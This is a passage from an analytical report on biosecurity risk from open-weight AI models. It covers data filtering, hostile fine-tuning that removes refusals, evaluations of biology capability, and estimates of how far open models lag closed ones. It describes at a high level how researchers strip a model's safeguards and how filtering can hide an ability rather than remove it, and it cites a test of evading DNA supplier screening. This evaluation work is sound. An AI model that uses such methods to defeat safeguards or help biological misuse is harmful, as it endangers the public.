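For language models, the best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which reports the filtering experiment that the policy explainer describes. The models kept their general abilities, and they still did poorly on questions related to biological threats after up to 10,000 steps of hostile further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).

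That is much more resistance than refusal training offers, but 300 million tokens is a small amount for a large developer. Beam's original training used 23.8 trillion, about 80,000 times as many. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with millions of dollars to spend, who could train the model on far more tokens than O'Brien and colleagues tested.

A weaker filter may achieve very little. OpenAI removed some hazardous material before training gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut had mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. After both had been trained to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' findings, because if a fact appears in hundreds of documents, a model can still learn it from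 half of them.

Wallace and colleagues saw a possible benefit in this result, because an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. They also list the missing documents among the things that might have made their altered model stronger. Both could be true if the most hazardous documents help and more ordinary biology doesn't, but nobody has tested this on gpt-oss.

Reflection AI describes filtering out personal data and sexual content before training Beam, but no filter for biology. It plans filters aimed at specific harms for future models. For now, Beam's refusals seem to be the main protection in its weights against biological misuse.

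#### Models trained on DNA

Filtering has worked less well in biological foundation models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well this worked using a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval.

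The researchers first trained Evo 2 on some of the missing viruses, then measured how well it predicted the sequence of a related species they had held back. With less than an hour of computing on a single high-end chip, it predicted that sequence about as well as the harmless DNA in its original training data.

The knowledge generalized little beyond close relatives. When Wei and colleagues left a whole genus, the grouping above species, out of the training data, the model improved only modestly in one virus family and not significantly in another, even with much longer training.

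Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could predict how mutations affect a virus. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking, the original model scored 0.034 and the retrained one 0.164. The retrained model's score is close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. The researchers got a similar score without retraining by reading the model's internal activity instead of its normal output, so the filter had apparently hidden some of this ability without removing it.

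The same approach predicted how deadly different influenza strains are to mice, with a correlation of up to 0.46. But Llama 3.1, a language model with no training on DNA sequences, reached about 0.26 on the same test. Some of Evo 2's result may therefore reflect fairly simple patterns in the data, though its clear lead over Llama suggests it learned more than that.

Despite these findings, Evo 2 is not a practical tool for making weapons. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary for general readers, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe its predictions about mutations as far too weak for reliable misuse. The unfiltered protein model was about as weak, so the filter was not suppressing a strong ability in this case.

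#### Why filtering worked better for language models

The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of model learn different things. Much of the dangerous biology a language model learns consists of particular facts and practical tricks that someone wrote down. If a developer removes nearly every document that contains a trick from the training data, the model can't easily infer it from the rest of biology.

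A DNA model learns patterns that related organisms share through common ancestry. The sequences of one virus contain a lot of information about its close relatives, so a model trained without a species still learns much of that species' pattern, and a little further training on its relatives can restore the rest. The results by species and genus fit this explanation well.

The two studies also set different standards for recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about biological threats. Wei and colleagues tested whether a model could predict sequences and rank mutations, and they counted a return to fairly weak performance as recovery. Neither result can safely be applied to the other kind of model.

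### What to require from a developer

A claim that an open release adds little risk should be based on tests of a modified model. The developer should remove the refusals, give the model good tools and train it further in biology, then report how much money and expertise this took. A high refusal rate or a low score from a model that was still refusing is not a substitute for these tests.

A developer that alters its own model for testing should alter the comparison models in the same way. If it alters only its own, it will probably exaggerate how much the release adds, though this is at least a cautious error. If it alters none of them, a model that refuses often may look less capable than the others even when it is equally capable. A claim about what people can do with a model also needs a control group without AI.

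When a developer relies on filtering training data, a reader should ask what the filter removed and whether the model still lacks that knowledge after as much further training as a serious attacker could do. A general assurance that "harmful content" was removed isn't enough, because the filter may not have covered biology.

Outside experts should be able to test the altered version while the developer can still delay or cancel the release. The developer should also name and date its comparison models, because "no better than o3" meant something different in August 2025 than it would now. OpenAI met most of these conditions for gpt-oss, although it didn't alter the rival models or run a human trial. None of the 2026 developers in the table appears to have published a worst-case biology test of its own model.

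## Measuring how far open-weight models trail the frontier

The open-weight lag is the time open models take to catch up with a closed model. Several open models have probably now passed o3, the closed model OpenAI compared gpt-oss with. Published figures for the lag range from about two months to eighteen, partly because people use "lag" for different measurements.

### Three measures of the distance

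The usual measure starts from an open-weight model and looks back. If its weights came out on date *D* and it scored *S*, and *T* is the first date on which any closed model scored at least *S*, then

lag = *D* − *T*

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated how far Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the frontier. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and it scored 337 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

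Another measure is the gap in points between the best open model and the best closed one. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led the same index with 368, so the gap was 31 points.

A third quantity is how long an open model will take to match a given frontier model. Someone reading a new result for a frontier model usually wants to know this, but nobody can observe it until an open model catches up. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls it the forward-looking gap and the usual measure backward-looking.

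The three can diverge a long way. Take these invented models:

| Date | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Closed model A | 110 |
| 1 August | Closed model B | 130 |
| 1 October | Open model | 110 |

On 1 October the lag is four months and the gap is 20 points. The wait for an open model that scores 130 has already lasted two months. If one appears on 1 December, the wait will have been four months, the same as the lag. If open models instead improve by two points a month, they will take another ten months to reach 130, and the wait will have been twelve months. The lag published in October would be four months in either case.

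The lag also grows as time passes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, though neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. Readers should check whether an estimate gives the lag at release or on a later date.

The release date can be ambiguous too. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Counting from 23 October would cut the lag to 52 days. The later date is the right one for measuring the risk from altered models, because Moonshot could still filter requests or close accounts until it released the weights.

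### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A lag calculated from one benchmark soon becomes useless, because models reach the top score and researchers rarely run older models on the benchmarks that replace it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models on a single scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks.

The idea comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out a simple version. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body.) Each model has an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

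*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A model given only hard tests isn't penalised, because the calculation accounts for their difficulty. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points ahead would solve about 91% of them.

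The ECI applies the same principle to scores on whole benchmarks. Its points have no natural meaning, but the scores of a few models give a sense of the scale. In Epoch's 2025 data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

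For example, Epoch AI's May 2026 scores put Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, at 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. The best closed model on general sale when K2.6 came out was GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7), so the gap was 6.1 points. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) three days later, the gap rose to 7.8 points, but the lag was still five months.

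These scores are noisy. The interval around K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. Epoch therefore resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous, since a model that is probably worse can count as equal. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, its estimate of the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six.

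### The published estimates

Epoch AI has estimated the general lag several times, and its two latest estimates use different methods. In October 2025, it plotted the capabilities of the best closed and best open models since January 2023 as two lines and averaged the time gap between them. In May 2026, it calculated, for each day since the start of the year, how long before that day the frontier had first reached the level of the best open model.

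yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis, as Raschka did later. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models complete half the time.

Three estimates are specific to cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used short hacking tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. CAISI ran its own set of tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch, used a version of the ECI built for cybersecurity.

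| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023–2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 3.4 months |
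| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months in general, 4 in cybersecurity |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, general ability | About 3 and 6 months |

Epoch's two figures are weak evidence that the lag has grown. The interval around the first figure includes the second, and the later method also counts the days when the leading open model is just getting older. The gap in points grew only from 7 to 8.

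Raschka's two figures give the lag for two different open models on the same day. Ergo was the best American open model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best from any country. Someone who wants to misuse a model can download either, so the shorter lag is the one that matters for risk.

The choice of benchmarks makes a surprisingly large difference. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index but only the older GPT-5.2 on CAISI's tests, which is why its lag is 3.4 months in one row and six in another. The older model DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, is a more extreme case:

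- On Epoch's 2025 scores, the first closed models above it were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which came out three and a half months earlier.
- SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* rates it about level with GPT-4o, from seven and a half months earlier.
- yaroslavvb matches it with Claude 3 Opus, for a lag of 9.8 months.

The last figure is probably the least reliable. It comes from an index built around hard tests from 2026, on which all the older models score poorly, and yaroslavvb warns that the ranking of those models is noisy.

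Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says open models have trailed the frontier by 6 to 18 months throughout their history. This is an experienced observer's overall judgement, which may account for weaknesses that benchmarks miss, but readers can't check it as they can a date and a score.

#### A jump that the lag does not yet include

The cybersecurity results show that open models can trail closed ones by only a few months and still be far less capable. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 did about as well on AISI's short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. But in April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

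Kimi K3, a stronger open model released in July, still hadn't repeated them. According to NIST, it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a test of 41 software flaws, those models achieved the most serious kind of break-in 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

A backward-looking lag can include a jump like this only after an open model has matched it. Counting back Barry's six to seven months from mid-October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April 2026, about when the jump began. The longer figure may therefore mean that the jump is starting to show in the lag, or it may just reflect different tests.

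### Biases in the estimates

#### Closed models that nobody outside can use

Most estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale, but the company had the model earlier. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Measuring from the announcement would add 117 days to the lag of any open model that matched o3.

Some models never go on general sale. Mythos Preview scored 57% on CAISI's test of software flaws, while GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, scored 41%. Leaving out models like Mythos Preview understates the frontier and the open models' lag behind it, as both Epoch and Raschka acknowledge. The omission matters a good deal for biology, because companies run their uplift trials on unreleased snapshots and restricted models, which may be some way ahead of any model in a public index.

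#### Training on a closed model's answers

A developer can collect a closed model's answers to many questions and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. This is much cheaper than discovering the same methods independently, and it can shorten the actual lag. But the copied ability may be narrower than benchmark scores suggest, because the developer chooses which questions to ask.

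Distillation may also help less with dangerous biology than with other subjects. If a product refuses virology questions, an open model's developer has no virology answers to copy from it. The open model could then catch up in mathematics and programming but remain further behind on pathogens. This reasoning seems sound, but no direct measurement supports it.

#### Tuning to the tests

Developers want good benchmark scores, and they can train on the questions in public benchmarks, intentionally or not. *How far behind are open models* tested for this by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. For each benchmark, it recorded when a closed model and an open model first passed 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. The lag was nearly twice as long on the private benchmarks.

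CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. Z.ai described the model's programming ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% against Opus 4.8's 61%, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% against Opus 4.8's 90.9%. The scores are closer on GPQA Diamond partly because both models answer about nine in ten questions correctly, which leaves little room for them to differ.

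The estimated lag of eight to ten months could be too long. People who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI has also had some access to one of the private mathematics tests, which may have raised closed models' scores. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so a closed model has more chances to reach a given score by luck.

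AISI also notes that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag could be shorter. This is a serious omission for assessing misuse, because the altered gpt-oss did much better than the released version on questions about biological threats.

### Whether the lag holds for biology

No one appears to have published an estimate of the open-weight lag for biology. AISI warns that its cybersecurity results do not support inferences about other capabilities, and the lag does vary between subjects. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly. A lag in understanding images could matter for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which about two-thirds of the questions include an image.

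The biology scores that exist allow three rough calculations.

The best estimate of the lag uses the 2025 comparison by Wallace and colleagues, in which the altered gpt-oss and a helpful-only o3 scored about the same on SecureBio's four question-and-answer tests. Refusals had little effect on that result. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and gpt-oss on 5 August, which gives a lag of 111 days. The altered gpt-oss still trailed o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, so the lag on those tests was longer.

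The second calculation uses World Class Biology, SecureBio's test of specialised knowledge. Kimi K3 scored 47.9% when Reflection AI tested it. GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had a raw score of about 53% even with its refusals counted as failures. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July 2026, so on this test Kimi K3 was at least seven and a half months behind. Raschka puts it 95 days behind in general ability. The two test scores came from different graders, which could account for the five-point difference, but the result suggests that Kimi K3 was further behind in biology than overall.

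VCT scores are almost no help in measuring the lag. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 56.4% on the text questions. Anthropic had reported 57% for Mythos Preview in April, which would make the lag about two months. But LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* lists 61.0% for Grok-4.1 Thinking, a closed model xAI released in November 2025, which would make the lag at least seven months. It isn't clear whether Grok's score includes the questions with images. GLM-5.2's score also has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the model could be anywhere from ahead of both closed models to about a year behind the first closed model at its level.

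The open model with the best general score may not be the best in biology. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models in 2025, no open model was consistently the best on the biosecurity tests.

#### How refusals shorten the apparent lag

Refusals affect every comparison that uses a closed product's raw biology score. Suppose a closed model released in January could answer 50% of a test correctly and one released in May could answer 60%. Each refuses a fifth of the questions at random, and graders count refusals as wrong, so the models score 40% and 48%. In August an open model that refuses nothing scores 48%. On the raw scores, it has matched the May model after three months. With the refusals removed, it hasn't matched the January model, so it is more than seven months behind.

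Real refusal rates can be much higher than a fifth. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of SecureBio's biology tests. If a closed model refused 90% of the questions, almost any open model that answered them would seem to have overtaken it. When CAISI put sensitive biology questions to the open model GLM-5.2 and several American models with their public safeguards on, GLM-5.2 complied more often and in more detail, but CAISI did not check whether its answers were correct.

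This bias can also affect general indexes. Mozilla points out that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 as a deployed system with fallbacks, so a weaker model answered whatever the safeguards blocked. The index includes GPQA, which has biology questions. If the scores Raschka used were produced the same way, Ergo may have matched a Fable 5 score that partly reflected the weaker model's answers, and the real lag would be longer than six months. The effect is probably small, because biology is a small part of the index.

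CAISI partly avoids the problem in its own ability tests by running them with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, though the models keep their refusal training. Correcting a closed model's score for refusals also helps, but that method has limits. A researcher who compares a helpful-only closed model with an open model that still refuses will make the opposite error and overstate the lag, because users can remove the open model's refusals.

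Measuring the lag in biology properly would require testing open and closed models on the same questions with the same graders, with refusals removed for both. Much of the data may already exist, since SecureBio's public dashboard covers nine companies and more than three years of biology scores, including scores on the VCT.

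## Projecting when a frontier capability becomes public

Even without a published estimate of the lag in biology, a reader can roughly forecast when an open-weight model will match a frontier result and check how well the same method would have worked in the past.

### The calculation

1. Choose a capability level. A benchmark score is the most practical choice, because benchmarks are the only biology evaluations that are easy to compare across companies and over time, as Ho and Berg point out.
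2. Find the date on which a closed model first reached that level, using the version closest to the model's underlying ability. That means a helpful-only version if results exist, and otherwise a refusal-corrected score from a version that refused little.
3. Add a range for the lag. Most published estimates, all of them for general ability or cybersecurity, fall between three and seven months.
4. Compare the resulting window with the scores of open-weight models that have come out since.

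If *T* is the date from step 2 and *L* is the lag, then

projected date = *T* + *L*

A projection has to start from the same event used to measure the lag, which for most published figures is the closed model's general release. The choice of start date hardly matters for GPT-5.5, because SecureBio finished testing the checkpoint only two weeks before release. It matters more for o3, which was released 117 days after it was announced. It could also matter for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was initially available only to a limited set of trusted organisations, from 26 June 2026, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

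### A back-test with o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and it scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). If open models lag by three to seven months, one would match that score between 16 July and 16 November 2025.

The best evidence of a match is the altered gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues tested, which equalled o3's performance after 111 days, early in the window. But anyone who wanted that version would have had to repeat OpenAI's training. The result is also an average over four tests, so it doesn't show that the model matched o3 on the VCT.

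A direct check would need the full VCT score of an open model from those months, and none appears to have been published in a comparable form. The main difficulty is the images, since a model that reads only text could score at most 31% on the whole test. The trade site eWeek gives 38.6% for DeepSeek-R1, an open model that cannot read images, in April 2025. Because this is above 31%, it almost certainly covers only the text questions. The score suggests that open models were not far behind when the test came out, but it can't be subtracted from o3's 43.8% to measure the gap.

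Later scores show only that an open model had probably passed o3 by April 2026, a year after o3's release. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 50.5% on the text questions in Reflection AI's comparison.

General ability is easier to date. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores 147.3. Qwen 3 Thinking, an open model released on 25 July 2025, scores 145.8, which is probably close enough to count as a match under Epoch's lenient rule. Qwen 3 Thinking came out 100 days after o3, which is inside the window.

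Kimi K2.5 (148.2) appears to be the first open model to score *higher* than o3. It came out on 27 January 2026, more than nine months after o3 and ten weeks after the window closed. Moonshot had released Kimi K2 Thinking in the last days of the window, but it scored only 145.6, and CAISI found it a modest improvement on the earlier DeepSeek V3.1. So the forecast for general ability was right if a match means a score too close to o3's to tell apart, but wrong if it means a higher score.

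### A back-test with GPT-5.5

The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 52.0% on the VCT in April 2026. SecureBio saw no refusals on this test, so the score should be close to the checkpoint's underlying ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, which puts the window between 23 July and 23 November 2026.

Reflection AI's November comparison of 13 open models used the same four question-and-answer tests as SecureBio, so each test can serve as a separate check. One of them, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, covers routine laboratory methods.

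| Test | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Best open model | Time after GPT-5.5's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0%, images included | GLM-5.2, 56.4%, text only | 54 days, but not comparable |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | Within about three months |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | Beam, 61% | No match in the comparison |
| World Class Biology | 53.2% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | No match in the comparison |

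On the VCT, GLM-5.2 seems to have matched the checkpoint before the window opened. But this compares the checkpoint's score on the original test with GLM-5.2's score on the text questions of a later revision. SecureBio also charts the checkpoint's score on the text questions alone, which would be a fairer comparison.

The start date is also uncertain. If the 61.0% that LLM Stats lists for Grok-4.1 Thinking is comparable, a closed model passed 52% at least five months before GPT-5.5, and the window ran from February to June 2026. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, would then fall at the very end of the window.

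The molecular biology test allows a cleaner comparison because it has no images. Kimi K3's weights came out in late July, at the start of the window. Its three-point lead is smaller than the margin of error for 200 questions, which is about seven points, so it may only have matched the model it was compared with.

On the pathogen test, no open model in the comparison reached the checkpoint's score. However, Reflection AI tested the models as released, and on this test it counted refusals as wrong answers without reporting how many there were. If Beam refused 6% of the questions, its score corrected for refusals would be about 65%, enough to match the checkpoint. The comparison also left out Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, so a match in the last weeks of the window is possible.

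The forecast fails most clearly on World Class Biology, and the miss is larger when step 2 is applied correctly. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 53% on its release on 11 December 2025, before GPT-5.5 did, so the window for that level closed on 11 July 2026. In November, the best open model in Reflection AI's comparison was still five points short. Unless the difference in graders explains the gap, open models had not caught up after about eleven months.

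The usual range worked fairly well for routine laboratory knowledge and badly for rare expertise. This pattern is plausible, but four tests are too few to establish it. SecureBio's public dashboard may allow a better check, because it scores every model with identical settings. It combines the results in a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch's general index. A lag calculated from the Bio Capabilities Index could replace the general lag in step 3.

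### Turning hidden points into months

An error about which version a study tested becomes an error in the date. Suppose refusals hide *d* points of a closed model's ability, and the best closed score rises by *s* points a month. Closed models then reached the published score *d*/*s* months earlier than it seems, and the formula becomes

projected date = *T* − *d*/*s* + *L*

The best VCT score in SecureBio's testing rose from 43.8% to 52.0% in a year, or about 0.7 points a month. At that rate, a score that understates a model's capability by five points shifts the projected date by about seven months, which is longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag.

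For example, suppose a closed product scores 47% on 1 July, with no correction for refusals. Adding three to seven months suggests that an open model will match it between October and February. But if refusals hid five points, the model would have scored 52% without them, and closed models had reached 47% around the previous December. The window then runs from March to the start of July, so an open model may already have matched the result by the day the researchers published it.

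Refusals always make the projected date too late. A product that refuses 10% of the VCT could score up to ten points lower than it would without refusals, which would make the date up to 14 months too late.

Other errors in a score convert to months in the same way:

- Publishing the best of several snapshots can add about two points to a closed model's score. This makes the projected date about three months too early.
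- The nine-point margin on a score from 107 questions is worth about 13 months either way.
- SecureBio's margin on the checkpoint's 52.0% is only 0.3 points, or less than two weeks, but it seems to cover only the variation between repeated runs. It doesn't cover the luck of which questions are on the test.

Comparing two models question by question on the same test would remove some of this noise.

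The conversion fails when a model refuses a whole task. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on getting past DNA suppliers' screening. The launch candidate refused outright, while the helpful-only version set a new record. Anyone who took the launch candidate's result as the frontier would conclude that open models had already overtaken it, since Kimi K3 scored 46.2% on a similar task in Reflection AI's tests. For this task, only the helpful-only result is a usable starting point for the projection.

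### What the projection assumes

#### Comparable test set-ups

Small technical differences in testing can move a score by several points. On three of the tests, Reflection AI's software asked models to answer in a template that contained a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign, and the software treated their answers as missing. Reflection AI noticed the problem and fixed it for every model. If it had missed the problem, it would have scored those open models too low and made the lag look longer.

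#### A steady trend

The rate of 0.7 points a month is an average, and actual progress comes in jumps. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks VCT scores, lists 44% for o3 in April 2025, 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. At a steady 0.7 points a month, closed models would have reached 45% in early June. No listed model reached that score until Opus 4.5, more than five months later. The list leaves out several leading models, so some of that delay may be due to missing data.

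Progress was also faster before o3. OpenAI's o1 scored 35% in December 2024, and the record rose by about two points a month over the next four months. At that pace, five hidden points equal only two and a half months of progress. The latest result, about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, is closer to what the slower rate would predict.

The rate of improvement has to be calculated from successive record scores, not from one company's successive models. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which had come out two months earlier. That suggests a rate of more than four points a month. But GPT-5.2 Pro already had a refusal-corrected score of 63.2% in December 2025, and the rate from that score is about 0.7 points a month. Five points of hidden capability equal about one month of progress at the first rate and seven months at the second.

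The same nine-point gap implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, compared with 53.2% for the April checkpoint. The finished model may have been better than the checkpoint, or SecureBio may have handled refusals or grading differently. Either way, basing a projection on the checkpoint's score instead of the later figure would lower the target level by about six points.

#### No ceiling

As scores approach the highest a test allows, *s* shrinks and the conversion from points to months stops making sense. Anthropic reported 57% on the VCT for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 58% for Mythos 5.1 in September, a gain of 0.2 points a month. At that rate, five hidden points would convert to more than two years.

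The practical ceiling may be well below 100%. When SecureBio introduced the test in 2025, it had seen a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. If the models are right about some of those, better models will still be marked wrong on them. Once the top score stops rising, it is better to switch to a harder test than to keep converting points into months.

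### Common mistakes

People often apply a general open-weight lag to biology, and there is some support for this. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, said that trends in other fields seem to line up with those in biology. SecureBio's article on BioTIER cites a lead of about four months for closed models when it argues that their biology safeguards offer little practical security. But the lag can differ between subjects even when open and closed models both improve steadily. In the GPT-5.5 back-test, the open models took about three months to catch up on one biology test and had not caught up after about eleven months on another. Three to twelve months is therefore a better starting range for biology than three to seven.

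Another mistake is to add the lag to a product's raw score. A product's refusals hide ability and, as Marshall and colleagues found, can change within weeks. If a company tightens its filter between two tests, the raw score may fall and the projected date may move by months, even though neither the closed model's ability nor the open models have changed.

Some open models match a frontier capability sooner than the average lag and others much later, as Kimi K2.5 did when it passed o3 on Epoch's index after nine months. Averages also tend to be too short, because they leave out levels that open models haven't yet reached, such as 53% on World Class Biology. The end of a projected window is therefore a good time to check whether an open model has matched the capability, but it doesn't prove that one has.

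Finally, a matched score doesn't mean the open model is equally useful to people. Cai points out that the VCT tests only single-turn conversations, in which a model answers one question. Someone doing laboratory work would ask follow-up questions, send photographs and need the model to detect its own earlier mistakes. Two models with the same VCT score could differ greatly in how well they do this. Kimi K3 scores more than twice as high as human experts on the text questions, yet most of the novices who used it in Reflection AI's planning trial scored zero.

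## What the projected date says about risk

Even if a projection correctly predicts when an open-weight model will match a frontier score, the public may not be in more danger from that date. The open model might add little to the help people can already get, or something other than a lack of knowledge might be stopping the people who would misuse it.

### What an open release adds

According to the marginal-risk argument, the danger that matters is whatever a release adds to the internet, to closed models and to the open models already in circulation. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the argument its first full statement. They set out six steps for assessing a threat:

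1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Show how much risk open models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The 2023 study on biological weapons left out four steps, including evidence of added risk. It showed that an open model could produce accurate information about pandemic viruses, but the same information was on the internet. The trials by RAND and OpenAI had also recently found no significant benefit from language models.

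Using the framework, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people. They expected the framework's results to change as models and defences improved.

In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with AI did far better on virology questions than novices with the internet alone, which is the kind of comparison the 2024 paper found missing. The trial used closed models, including o3, but several open models have probably passed o3 since. It is no longer plausible that open models at that level add nothing to a search engine on written biology tasks.

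The argument that a new model adds little risk beyond models already released is harder to answer. OpenAI relied on it for gpt-oss, and it is sound for a single release. But if ten open models come out in turn, and each raises the share of people who can complete a dangerous task by half a percentage point, every developer can truthfully report a small addition even though the share has risen by five points. A projected date refers to the first open model to reach a given level, whichever company releases it, and later models at that level add little because the first is already available.

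A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines its "High" level in biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so new open models don't move the baseline. A fixed baseline is better for judging how much danger AI has created overall, but a moving one is better for deciding whether withholding one more model would help.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, had a different emphasis by 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they write that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want to look beyond stopping the spread of models, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence. Their essay announces a research organisation and offers no new evidence about biology, so it can't show that resilience would be enough. But if they are right about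 availability, a projected date is best read as a deadline for preparing defences.

### Materials, skill and intent

Besides instructions, an attacker needs the desire to cause mass harm, materials and equipment, and the skill to do delicate work by hand. If any of these is out of reach, better advice makes no difference. The Active Site trial supports the view that skill matters, since most novices failed even with a laboratory and materials provided.

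How much this limits the risk depends on how the obstacles combine. Suppose that, among people who make an attempt, 40% get the plan right, 5% obtain the materials and 10% manage the laboratory work. If these chances are independent, 0.2% succeed. A model that raises the first figure to 80% doubles the success rate to 0.4%. The other obstacles keep the success rate low, but they don't reduce the proportional increase unless one of them stops everyone.

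AI may also weaken the other obstacles. Harvard's Belfer Center says the physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening, and argues that AI can replace some of the unwritten know-how that scientists acquire over decades. The Active Site trial is better evidence because researchers watched people do the work, but it covers only models from mid-2025.

Access to materials depends partly on policy. In August 2026, RAND published a report with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, reports that they include disrupting access to the materials. Anyone reassured by the materials bottleneck therefore has good reason to want tighter controls on suppliers. The RAND report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that most of the dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed".

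Intent is the hardest part to estimate. A new open model probably doesn't make anyone want to start a pandemic, but someone who already wants to might decide that the model makes an attempt worthwhile. Similarly, RAND treats public health preparedness as a deterrent because an attack that doctors would quickly contain is less attractive. None of the trials measured intent, so any estimate of the absolute risk includes a guess about it.

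### Novices or experts

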